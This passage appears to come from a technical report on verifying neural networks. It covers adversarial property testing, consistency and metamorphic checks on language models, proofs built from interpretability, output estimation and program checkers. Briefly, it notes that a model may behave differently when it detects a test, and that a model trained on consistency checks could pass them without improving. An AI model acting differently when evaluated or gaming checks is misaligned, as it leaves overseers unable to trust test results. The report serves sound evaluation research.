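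Longer sums also catch more errors. If f is 1%-far from linear, it fails a check on 20 inputs and their sum with probability at least 16%, compared with about 3% for the usual three-input check. For 1,000-bit inputs, 18 rounds (738 queries) are enough for 95% confidence, compared with 303 queries when nobody interferes.

In other groups, checks that add many inputs can miss errors. For example, the function a + b + 1 modulo 113 is wrong on every pair, but it passes every check that adds 114 pairs. The sum of the 114 outputs is off by 114, which is 1 modulo 113, and the output for the summed pair is also off by 1. *Homomorphism Testing with Resilience to Online Manipulations* describes this type of failure and avoids it by randomly adding some inputs and subtracting others.

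Random examples are a simpler solution for modular addition because an adversary can't predict them. An adversary would need to change more than 10²⁸ values after each call to have even a 1% chance of affecting one of the 301 random calls that certify the 60-bit network.

Arora and colleagues prove that testing whether a function on n bits is linear is impossible if an adversary can change more than 20ε² · 2ⁿ entries of its table after each query, where ε is the distance from linearity that the test must detect. For ε = 1%, this limit is 0.2% of the table per query. After five queries, the adversary can have changed 1% of the table, which is enough to hide every error in a function at distance 1%, and five queries were probably too few to find an error. An operator who replaces the whole model at once far exceeds this limit.

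Some properties can become impossible to test when an adversary erases entries during the test. In the list 2, 1, 4, 3, …, n, n − 1, each entry is out of order with only one other entry. Once the tester reads an entry, the adversary can erase its partner, so the tester never sees a violation. Kalemaj and colleagues prove that with one erasure per query, no number of queries is enough to test whether a list is sorted. The same is true of the Lipschitz property, which requires that the output never change by more than the input does. Guarantees that small input changes cause only small output changes are of this type.

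If the adversary can save up erasures, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues find that sortedness can be tested only when t, the number of erasures per query, is below roughly ε, or about one erasure per hundred queries for ε = 1%. But if the tester gets two answers at a time, before the adversary can react, it can tolerate a number of changes between pairs of queries that is nearly proportional to the length of the list. For polynomials of degree d over bits, with queries answered one at a time, the number of queries must grow at least as fast as (log t)ᵈ.

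These guarantees all concern f as it was before the first query, so the certificate may no longer apply if an operator changes the model after the test. Even if the weights never change, a model can behave differently when it detects a test, and its correct answers during the test are then weak evidence about its answers in use.

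## What consistency checks have shown about trained models

Researchers have applied many consistency relations to trained models, usually to find errors rather than to certify the models. The relation f(a, b) = f(b, a), which addition satisfies, shows why. Suppose a network trained to add modulo 113 returns 12 for (5, 7) and 13 for (7, 5). Without knowing the correct sum, a tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong. But a network that computes a + b + 1 modulo 113 would return 13 for both, and it would satisfy the relation on every pair while getting every sum wrong.

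The share of a model's outputs that are wrong is at least half the rate at which it fails a consistency check on uniformly random pairs. A low failure rate does not put an upper limit on that share.

### Addition by language models

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?*, tested whether swapping the two numbers in an addition problem changes how language models answer. They wrote 50,000 pairs of numbers up to 2⁶⁴ in both orders and gave most of the models each of the resulting 100,000 problems ten times. They counted a violation when a model consistently got one order right and the other wrong. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had 1,771 violations, or about 3.5% of the pairs. Google's Gemma 2 27B had 1,086 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B had 278.

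This count depends on knowing the correct sum, so it isn't a pure consistency check. It leaves out pairs where the model gives two different wrong answers, which also violate commutativity, and pairs where it gives the same wrong answer twice, which no commutativity check can detect. Gemma 2 27B answered 83.65% of the problems correctly, so it got roughly 16,000 wrong. The 1,086 violations account for about 7% of those errors.

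Yan and colleagues also replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols, such as y for 7 and c for 9, which should change only the symbols in the answer. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 99.81% to 7.51%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 93.39% to 9.59%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy on the renamed problems, at 55.99%.

The number of commutativity violations also fell. Gemma 2 27B had 1,086 before the digits were renamed and only 7 afterward, because a violation requires one right answer and the model got just 2.62% of the renamed problems right. The lower count therefore doesn't show that the model adds better in unfamiliar symbols.

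Further training on one notation did not help with the other. Training a small Qwen model on ordinary sums raised its accuracy on them from 83% to 97%, while its accuracy on renamed sums fell from 0.58% to zero. Training on renamed sums raised accuracy on those to 31% but reduced accuracy on ordinary sums to zero.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns instead of applying the rules of addition. Their results show that the models depend on familiar notation. This is weaker evidence about ordinary sums, because renamed digits are probably rare in training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 99.81% of the problems that users would actually send.

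*AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested newer models by comparing their answers with the correct sums instead of with each other. It gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models 100 random addition problems each at every length from 1 to 100 digits, with an instruction to write only the answer. Accuracy dropped well below 100% on longer numbers for every model except the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most models got a noticeable share of problems wrong at 20 digits, which is slightly longer than a 60-bit number. A limited search found no published test of commutativity on models released in 2026.

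### Chess, forecasts and bail

Addition always has a reference answer to check against, but *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses tasks where nobody can easily say whether an individual answer is right.

They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They also asked language models to forecast events and to decide whether defendants should get bail.

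| Relation | Model | Cases | What counts as a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns leaves its rating unchanged | Leela | 200,000 | Ratings differ by more than 0.25 | 0.6% |
| Playing the engine's recommended move leaves the rating unchanged | Leela | 400,000 | Same | 0.2% |
| Playing the only legal move leaves the rating unchanged | Leela | 400,000 | Same | 0.05% |
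| Swapping the two players' positions leaves the rating unchanged | Leela | 400,000 | Same | 0.01% |
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | GPT-4 | 175 | Score above 0.2 | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | GPT-4 | 104 | Same | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of records and running totals move in only one direction over time | GPT-4 | 50 | Same | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule, P(A given B)·P(B) = P(B given A)·P(A) | GPT-4 | 51 | Same | 58.8% |
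| A worse criminal record never turns a refusal of bail into approval | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,560 | Any such change | 5% |

The rates depend heavily on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.05 raises the rate in the first row to 20.2%. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation, so a difference of just 0.04 counts as a violation. The probabilities of an event and its opposite count as a violation only if their sum differs from 1 by more than 0.2. GPT-4's rate of 58.8% therefore doesn't show that it was five times worse at Bayes' rule than at opposites.

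The chess violations are rare but can be serious. If two ratings that should be equal differ by 0.5, at least one is off by 0.25 or more. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning before the move it recommended and 0% afterwards, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. When Leela searched eight times as many positions before giving a rating, the number of violations fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

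A targeted search can also find inconsistencies more often than random sampling does. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the most promising positions, to look for boards on which Leela's ratings were inconsistent. The ratings differed by more than 0.75 in up to 0.2% of the positions it produced, compared with 0.01% of random positions.

A similar effect appeared in a small language model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most reversed 50% of its "no violation" predictions.

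Some violations in the language models come from random variation between runs. When Fluri and colleagues asked the same forecasting question four times without rewording it, this variation accounted for less than a fifth of the violations above the threshold.

They also tried prompting GPT-4 to state the opposite question and answer both together. Violations for opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, while those for rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and those for Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each increase amounts to only five cases and could easily be chance, but the improvement showed no sign of spreading to the other relations.

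Fluri and colleagues point out that a model can have faults even when the checks find no violations. An engine that rated every position as a draw would pass all four chess checks, and a model that refused everyone bail would pass the bail check.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

A consistency check could still be useful if consistent models tend to be accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using questions that had resolved after the models' training data ended. For each of ten relations between questions, they gave most forecasters 500 groups of related questions, asking each question separately.

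Their main measure of inconsistency is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a particular kind of market. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a candidate will win and a 60% chance that the same candidate will not. A trader can sell a one-dollar bet on each outcome for 60 cents, collecting $1.20 and paying out only one dollar. Forecasts for opposite events should add up to 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% are ten points off and barely count as a violation. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also ten points off, but they score more than five times as high because the measure is stricter near certainty.

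On this measure, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed 18% to 66% of checks, depending on the relation tested and the source of the questions.

Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table gives the correlation between each forecaster's average violation and its Brier score. A high positive value means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The last column shows the result of applying each relation to a forecaster that always answers 50%.

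| Relation | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles | Does "always 50%" pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A)·P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Reworded questions get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
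| If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| P(A) is the average of its values with and without B, weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

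A forecaster with no knowledge can therefore pass seven of the ten checks. On the news questions, the three checks it fails are the three that best predict accuracy. The pattern is weaker on the market questions, where one of those three has a correlation of only 0.20.

Passing all ten checks doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since any coherent set of probabilities passes. For example, a forecaster could be certain of a possible but false version of events in which every question turns out the opposite way. Its forecasts would be consistent, but its Brier score would be 1, the worst possible.

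The correlations come from a small group of forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues excluded any that did worse than always answering 50%. Better models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test without forecasting questions, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined consistency measure correlated only slightly more strongly, at 0.62 and 0.49.

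Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusts the forecasts to make them consistent. This reduced violations of the relations the system used, but did not reliably improve accuracy, as measured by the Brier score, or consistency on the other relations. The researchers warn that a model trained to pass consistency checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any better.

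Training for accuracy seems to help with consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that when Chandak and co-authors trained a forecaster on the outcomes of events, it also violated fewer of Paleka and colleagues' consistency relations, even though the training did not target them. This makes sense because correct probabilities have to be consistent, although a forecaster can be consistent and still be wrong.

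*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a way to improve both consistency and accuracy. According to the paper, forecasting systems still commonly break basic rules when they answer questions one at a time. For example, a system may give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%. The proposed method collects the system's reasoning on a group of related questions and uses it to reconcile the forecasts. This reasoning may show which of two conflicting forecasts is mistaken, which can't be determined from the probabilities alone.

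*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found far fewer problems. Most of the models it tested scored very well on two relations, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for outcomes that imply each other. Both relations compare possible outcomes of a single event, and forecasts for these may be easier to keep consistent than answers to separately worded questions about different events.

### Metamorphic testing

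Software engineers call this method metamorphic testing. Chen and co-authors introduced it in 1998 for programs whose correct outputs are hard to determine. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how outputs must be related when their inputs are related in a certain way. The tester starts with a source input, alters it to make a follow-up input, and compares the outputs. For a program that squares numbers, changing x to −x should leave the output unchanged.

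In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations for language tasks from 44 papers. They applied 36 of them to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and identifying how two things in a text are related.

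Across 561,267 tests, the models' outputs violated the relations 18% of the time on average, with rates for individual relations ranging from 0% to 80%. The highest rate came from swapping two things whose relationship has a direction. For example, if a model outputs that A is the parent of B, it should also output that B is the child of A.

Cho and colleagues then checked more than 900 violations by hand and found that only 62% were real errors by the model. The other 38% were false alarms, some of which arose because the alteration changed the input too much. For example, one test misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile but still required the same answer. Others arose because the comparison treated two acceptable answers as different, such as "son" and "successor" for the relation between Charles II and Charles I. Checking that a model of squaring gives the same output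 for x and −x raises no such false alarms, because x and −x have exactly the same square and numbers can be compared exactly.

*LLMORPH* (2026), the paper describing the testing tool, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Therefore, unlike a commutativity violation rate, an observed violation rate of 18% can't be used as a lower limit on the error rate.

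Passing a consistency check is also weak evidence that a model's answer is correct. Cho and colleagues, who had labels for the source inputs, found that the relation held in about 27% of all tests even though the source answer was wrong. This can happen because an incorrect answer often stays the same when the input changes slightly.

The comparison is clearest for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, because the tester can compare its three possible labels exactly. About 29% of source answers were wrong overall, and 28% were wrong in the tests where the relation held. Passing the check therefore barely changed the chance that the source answer was right.

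The checks did find some errors that the labels missed. In about 11% of all tests, the source answer was right but the relation failed, which suggests an error on the follow-up input or a false alarm. Cho and colleagues recommend using the method to choose which inputs people should label. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) adds that a failure is harder to fix in a language model than in ordinary software, where a failed test points to a place in the code. The cause of a model's error may be spread over billions of parameters.

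### Which relations could support a certificate

A certificate needs relations that are robust and that few functions satisfy. None of the relations in these experiments meets both conditions.

Commutativity is robust, but far too many functions satisfy it for a commutativity check to identify the intended one. The same is true of the check that swaps the players' positions in chess, which, like commutativity, links each input to only one other.

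The recommended-move check resembles the step relation f(x + 1) = f(x) + 1. If every finished game had the right rating and every other position's rating matched the best rating reachable in one move, working backwards would show that every rating was right. However, a single wrong rating near the end of a game could make a huge number of earlier ratings wrong without causing any more violations. Even the full set of these relations would therefore not be robust, and Fluri and colleagues tested only the move that Leela recommended.

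Any coherent set of probabilities satisfies the forecasting relations, even if the probabilities are inaccurate. Many of the language relations only approximate the intended behaviour, so a correct model can violate them and cause a false alarm.

The linearity test, together with two more values, meets both conditions for addition modulo p. A limited search found no published experiment that applied this test or the low-degree test, with its guarantee, to a trained network. The closest work it found was a theoretical study by Czumaj and Sohler, whose main example is a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a yes/no output.

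Experiments may be lacking because there is little need for them, since a short program can compute most of the functions with known robust relations. The amount of computation is not the obstacle, because the test for addition modulo a 60-bit prime takes only 307 runs. The 100,000 problems that Yan and colleagues gave to language models would have been enough for about 325 such tests.

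## Stronger guarantees from the weights and from checking each answer

A network's weights determine its output on every input, so analyzing them can support guarantees that no feasible number of test runs could. The network's owner can also check each answer as it arrives instead of certifying the whole function.

### Testing a network by sampling its weights

Czumaj and Sohler study networks with n input bits, m hidden ReLU units and one output, which is 1 if the final sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Every weight lies between −1 and 1. They call a network (ε, δ)-far from a target function if bringing it within distance δ of the target would require changing more than a fraction ε of the weights in some layer, and (ε, δ)-close otherwise.

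The main target is the function that always outputs 0. Testing for it also lets us test whether two functions f and g are equal, because they are equal exactly when ReLU(f − g) + ReLU(g − f) is 0 on every input. Deciding from the weights whether a network always outputs 0 is NP-hard, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Without the ReLU units, the network would be linear, and it would be enough to check whether any input bit has a positive overall weight.

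The tester settles for less than an exact answer:

1. Pick some input nodes and some hidden units at random. How many depends on ε but not on n or m.
2. Read the weights that connect them, and the sampled units' output weights.
3. Try every input to this small network and subtract a fixed margin, or bias, from each final sum.
4. Reject if any result is still positive.

Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs, every hidden unit gives weight ½ to the first 500 and −1 to the other 500, and all the output weights are 1. The network outputs 1 only if the 1s in the first half outnumber those in the second by more than two to one. A random input satisfies this with probability about 2 × 10⁻²⁴, so sampling random inputs would almost certainly miss the fault. But 20 randomly chosen input nodes almost always include several from the first half, and switching on only those first-half nodes makes every hidden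 unit positive. The smaller network with only these 20 input nodes has about a million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all.

Czumaj and Sohler prove that the advantage can be this large in general. For a constant ε and an exponentially small δ, there are far networks that their tester rejects but on which random sampling takes exponentially many inputs, on average, to produce a 1.

The proof shows that a far network has an input on which the final sum is large, on the order of εnm. Sampling the nodes shrinks this sum roughly in proportion, so it stays above the margin. For a network that always outputs 0, sampling can push a sum only slightly above zero, so it stays below the margin. Each input to the small network is also an input to the full one, with the unsampled bits set to 0. The number of these inputs does not grow with n, so the tester can try them all without a large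 risk that one gives a sum above the margin by chance.

The method reads on the order of ln²(1/(ελ))/ε⁶ weights, where λ is the allowed probability of error. For ε = 10% and λ = 5%, this is 28 million before the constant factor, which is more than all the weights in a network with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 hidden units, so the method saves work only on larger networks. With two hidden layers, the factor 1/ε⁶ becomes 1/ε¹⁶, or 10¹⁶ at the same ε.

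These counts also assume that the tester may occasionally reject a correct network. A tester that never does must read a number of weights at least proportional to m. If it reads too few, some choice of the unread weights would make the network output 0 everywhere, so the weights it has read don't prove a fault.

### What a distance between networks means

A network can pass this test and still be wrong on almost every input. An example is a network with 10,000 hidden units, where one unit adds up all the inputs and the other 9,999 have output weight 0. It outputs 1 on every input except the all-zero one, so it is wrong almost everywhere if the target is the constant 0 function. But changing one output weight would correct every error, so for ε = 1% the network counts as close to the target, and the tester may accept it. The tester will also usually miss a single hidden unit that changes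 one output, because it reads only a sample of the weights.

The definition also means that, with ε = 10% and δ = 1%, every network of this kind with more than a few thousand inputs and at least ten hidden units is close to either the constant 0 function or OR, which outputs 1 unless every input is 0. Both functions are monotone, so a valid tester for monotonicity could accept all these networks without reading any weights. Such a tester would be useless to the owner of a loan model that should never penalise extra income.

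The guarantee also depends on the uniform input distribution. Czumaj and Sohler prove that if the distribution is unknown, testing for the constant 0 function takes at least on the order of n^(1 − 1/k) queries for every constant k. Their construction for k = 2 divides the input nodes into random pairs, and every input the distribution can produce switches on exactly one pair. In the hidden units that raise the final sum, both members of a pair have the same weight, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so switching on a pair adds 2 half the time, or 1 on average. In the hidden units that lower the sum, the weights are independent and the average reduction is only 8/9, so the network outputs 1.

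If the weights in the raising units were independent as well, the average there would be only ½ and the network would output 0. The tester can't tell the two cases apart until it reads weights from both members of a pair, which takes about √n queries by the birthday paradox. Sampling the inputs in use doesn't help, because each input has only two 1s among its n bits and finding them takes too many queries.

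Czumaj and Sohler can test some functions with a number of queries that doesn't depend on the network's size, but these functions are all nearly constant. Addition is far more complicated, and certifying from the weights that a network computes it has so far required an explanation of that particular network.

### Proofs built from an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned such explanations into proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are only 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so they could test every one and compare each proof with the model's true accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models.

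The networks have one attention step, which takes a weighted average of information about the four numbers. Gross and colleagues found that the weight on a number grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by 1. The largest number therefore dominates the average, and the network copies it to the output.

Their most accurate short proof uses a convexity argument. Because attention takes averages, correct answers on a set of simple inputs, each with at most three different numbers, imply correct answers on the more varied inputs made from the same numbers. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number, so they can group many cases and assume the worst for each group.

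| Proof | Average certified accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Check the simple inputs | 95.3% | 2²⁵, or 34 million |
| Group the cases by the size of the numbers | 70.2% | 2²¹, or 2.1 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Approximate one minor component, with a crude bound on the error | 0.0003% | 2²¹ |

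The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than trying every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Its bound is certain, whereas a bound from a random sample holds only at some level of confidence, but the sample would give a tighter bound. With 3,000 random inputs, an average network from this set would make two or three errors, and its owner could claim an accuracy of at least about 99.7% at 95% confidence.

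The shortest proofs are weak because they overestimate how much small errors accumulate. The attention weights come from multiplying several matrices, and replacing the product with its largest component causes only a small error. But if the proof simplifies each matrix separately and assumes that the errors combine in the worst possible way, its error bound becomes orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, too large to certify anything. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. This would be a serious problem in larger networks, which have many more components.

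The tightness of the bound depends on the quality of the explanation as well as the length of the proof. Among proofs of the same type, the bound was tighter for networks whose attention followed the simple rule more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends grading an explanation with a program that uses it and the weights to compute a worst-case bound on accuracy. A better explanation should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof.

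### How a network adds modulo p

Modular addition is a good candidate for such a proof because researchers can write down weights that perform it. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gives them for a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. Each unit has a frequency k and three phases, φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃. Its weights for a, b and a candidate answer c are

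cos(2πka/p + φ₁), cos(2πkb/p + φ₂) and cos(2πkc/p + φ₃).

The unit adds the first two values and squares the result. Squaring multiplies the two cosines together, and a trigonometric identity turns this product into a wave that depends on a + b and another that depends on a − b. Multiplying the first wave by the weight for c gives, among other terms,

½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃).

Gromov chooses the phases so that φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. The phases in this term then cancel, so the term reaches its maximum of ½ at the right answer in every unit. The other terms keep phases that vary randomly from unit to unit, so they mostly cancel when the network sums many units.

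One frequency would not separate the candidates well, because for p = 113 the best wrong answer would get 99.85% of the right answer's score. If the network adds up the cosines for all 56 frequencies, the right answer gets 56 and every wrong answer gets −½. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed relies on the same effect with only five main frequencies.

Gromov found that ordinary training produces weights close to these. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a ReLU network with 512 hidden units for p = 23. After training, each unit had a single frequency, and together the units covered all 11. This network uses the same input weights for a and b, and each unit's output phase is twice its input phase.

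He and colleagues prove that these units together compute a flawed indicator of the right answer. If the units square their inputs, for example, the squares of the separate waves for a and b also line up with the output wave, so the candidates 2a and 2b each get about half the right answer's score. For the pair (5, 7), the network gives its highest score to 12, but 10 and 14 each get about half that score. In Gromov's version, a and b have independent phases, which suppress the extra peaks at 2a and 2b.

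For the idealised network, this explanation gives a very short proof. The score depends only on a + b − c, so checking the 113 possible values of that difference covers all 12,769 pairs. For a trained network, the proof also has to bound the leftover terms. If they never change a score by as much as half the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one, the network is right on every pair. Bounding them runs into the difficulty that Gross and colleagues met. Hundreds of leftover waves may nearly cancel in practice, but a proof that uses only their sizes must allow for them all adding up.

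An explanation of one network may not apply to another, even one trained on the same task. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained networks on modular addition with 10% of the training labels randomised. With a small amount of weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, the network got nearly every test pair right. Without weight decay, it memorised the training set, including the false labels, and got every test pair wrong. A proof therefore has to start from the weights of the network in question.

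### Estimating an average from the structure

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of how errors typically combine. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which provided funding for their project, is working on such estimates. In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* set the goal of estimating a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. If the output is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this average is the error rate.

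ARC gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only if three events occur together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the events are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing a catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. This saving depends on independence. If the three events always happened together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

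ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every network, and calls this the matching sampling principle. For each architecture there should be an estimator that takes the weights, a tolerance ε and an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights. It may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, or 10,000 runs for ε = 1%. Its squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what sampling achieves in that time. The full version adds a second input, chosen at random, and requires accurate estimates on average over its values, so that the explanation can't just state the answer.

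The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC does not define formally. Roughly, it must deduce the average from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose an estimator's explanation suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs that the estimator tries. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. According to ARC, a mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 inputs to the rest.

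The strongest published result is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies plain feedforward networks on Gaussian inputs. Its method starts with the mean and covariance of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. It also tracks higher-order cumulants, which describe how far the values in a layer depart from a Gaussian distribution.

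For a network with n units per layer, sampling needs on the order of n²/ε² operations to reach a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their method needs on the order of n/ε². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and an ε no larger than about 1/n. The error is averaged over random weights.

The experiments used networks with 256 ReLU units per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed calculation did worse than sampling.

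The method is especially useful for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many random runs would usually include no such event. The method outperformed the alternatives down to probabilities of roughly one in 50 million. An owner worried about a failure like the one at a = 0, which affects one pair in 10¹⁸, would need this kind of estimate for a trained network.

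Nobody has yet shown how to produce one. Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for trained networks will require a record of the training process, because training creates structure that random weights lack. They also leave open whether estimators can match sampling in very deep or narrow networks. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. The existing methods also need a formula for the input distribution, which exists for uniformly distributed pairs of numbers but not for the photographs that users send.

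Even a full solution would not be a certificate, because ARC asks for estimates that are accurate on average and does not require the estimator to verify the explanation it receives. That is reasonable when the developer produces the explanation during training, but a buyer who gets both the network and the explanation from an untrusted supplier would have no protection against a false explanation.

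### Checking one answer at a time

A user who needs the right answer to one question may not care how the network performs on others. Blum and Kannan designed program checkers for this situation. A checker receives a program, an input x and the program's answer for x, and may run the program on other inputs. With high probability, it accepts if the program is right on every input, and rejects if the answer for x is wrong, whatever the program does on other inputs.

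The earlier tests for addition can be combined into such a checker. The user runs the two-stage test, which takes 307 runs of the network, then computes a + b by self-correction with nine votes, which takes 18 more. The user accepts the network's own answer if it matches the corrected one. A network more than 1% away from addition passes the two-stage test at most 5% of the time. If the network is closer than that, the corrected answer is almost certainly right, so the user will almost certainly reject a wrong answer.

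Some functions have checks that take much less computation and need only the answer. Rūsiņš Freivalds found one for matrix multiplication in the 1970s. Suppose a network outputs C as the product of the matrices A and B. The user draws a list r of random 0s and 1s, one for each column of C, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is right, the two are always equal.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the network returns 51 in place of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

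| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

The check finds this error half the time, and it finds any other error at least as often. If C is wrong, the matrix C − AB has a nonzero entry in some row, and one entry of r multiplies it. Changing that entry of r from 0 to 1, with the others fixed, changes the row's result, so the check can miss the error for at most one of the two values.

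For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes a billion multiply-and-add steps. One round of the check takes about three million, and 20 rounds take about 60 million. A wrong product passes all 20 rounds with probability below one in a million. If the matrix entries are numbers modulo a 60-bit prime p, the user can draw each entry of r from all p values instead of from 0 and 1. A wrong product then passes a single round with probability at most 1/p, which is less than two in 10¹⁸.

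This guarantee holds for any network and any pair of matrices, including pairs that a hostile supplier chose to make the network fail. The check covers only the answer the user received, so the argument that an exact certificate requires trying nearly every input doesn't apply. The user also doesn't need to know the input distribution, and the network may change between questions. However, a bad network will often leave the user without an answer.

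### Models that prove their answers

Many answers are hard to check on their own but easy to check with some supporting evidence. Suppose a model outputs 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198. Dividing both numbers by 18 confirms that it is a common divisor, but not that it is the greatest. If the model also outputs 4 and −5, the user can verify that 4 · 252 − 5 · 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must divide the left-hand side, so it also divides 18 and cannot be larger than 18.

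Interactive proofs generalise this idea. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes a prover with unlimited computing power that tries to convince a verifier, which has limited time and asks random questions, that a statement is true. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement with high probability. Soundness means that even a cheating prover has only a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false one. The statement can be that a function has a particular value at a particular input (*Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems*, 2021), so the same definitions cover a single answer from a model.

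Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum brought this into machine learning with self-proving models, which learn to give an answer and then convince a verifier that the answer is right. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the verifier is fixed and written by hand. Soundness must hold against every prover, while the model's success in convincing the verifier is averaged over an input distribution.

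A change in the inputs can therefore lower the model's success rate without weakening the guarantee against false answers. Suppose a model convinces its verifier on 95% of typical inputs, and the verifier accepts a false answer with probability at most one in a million. If users start to send unfamiliar inputs, the success rate may fall to 50% or to zero, but the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer is still at most one in a million for each question. After the same change, an ordinary network that errs on doublings would give many wrong answers that look right.

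The verifier also lets an owner without a reference measure the model by drawing random inputs and counting how often the verifier accepts. If it accepts all 299 answers in a sample, the model's success rate on that distribution is at least 99%, at 95% confidence. The model's accuracy may be higher, because it can give the right answer with a faulty proof.

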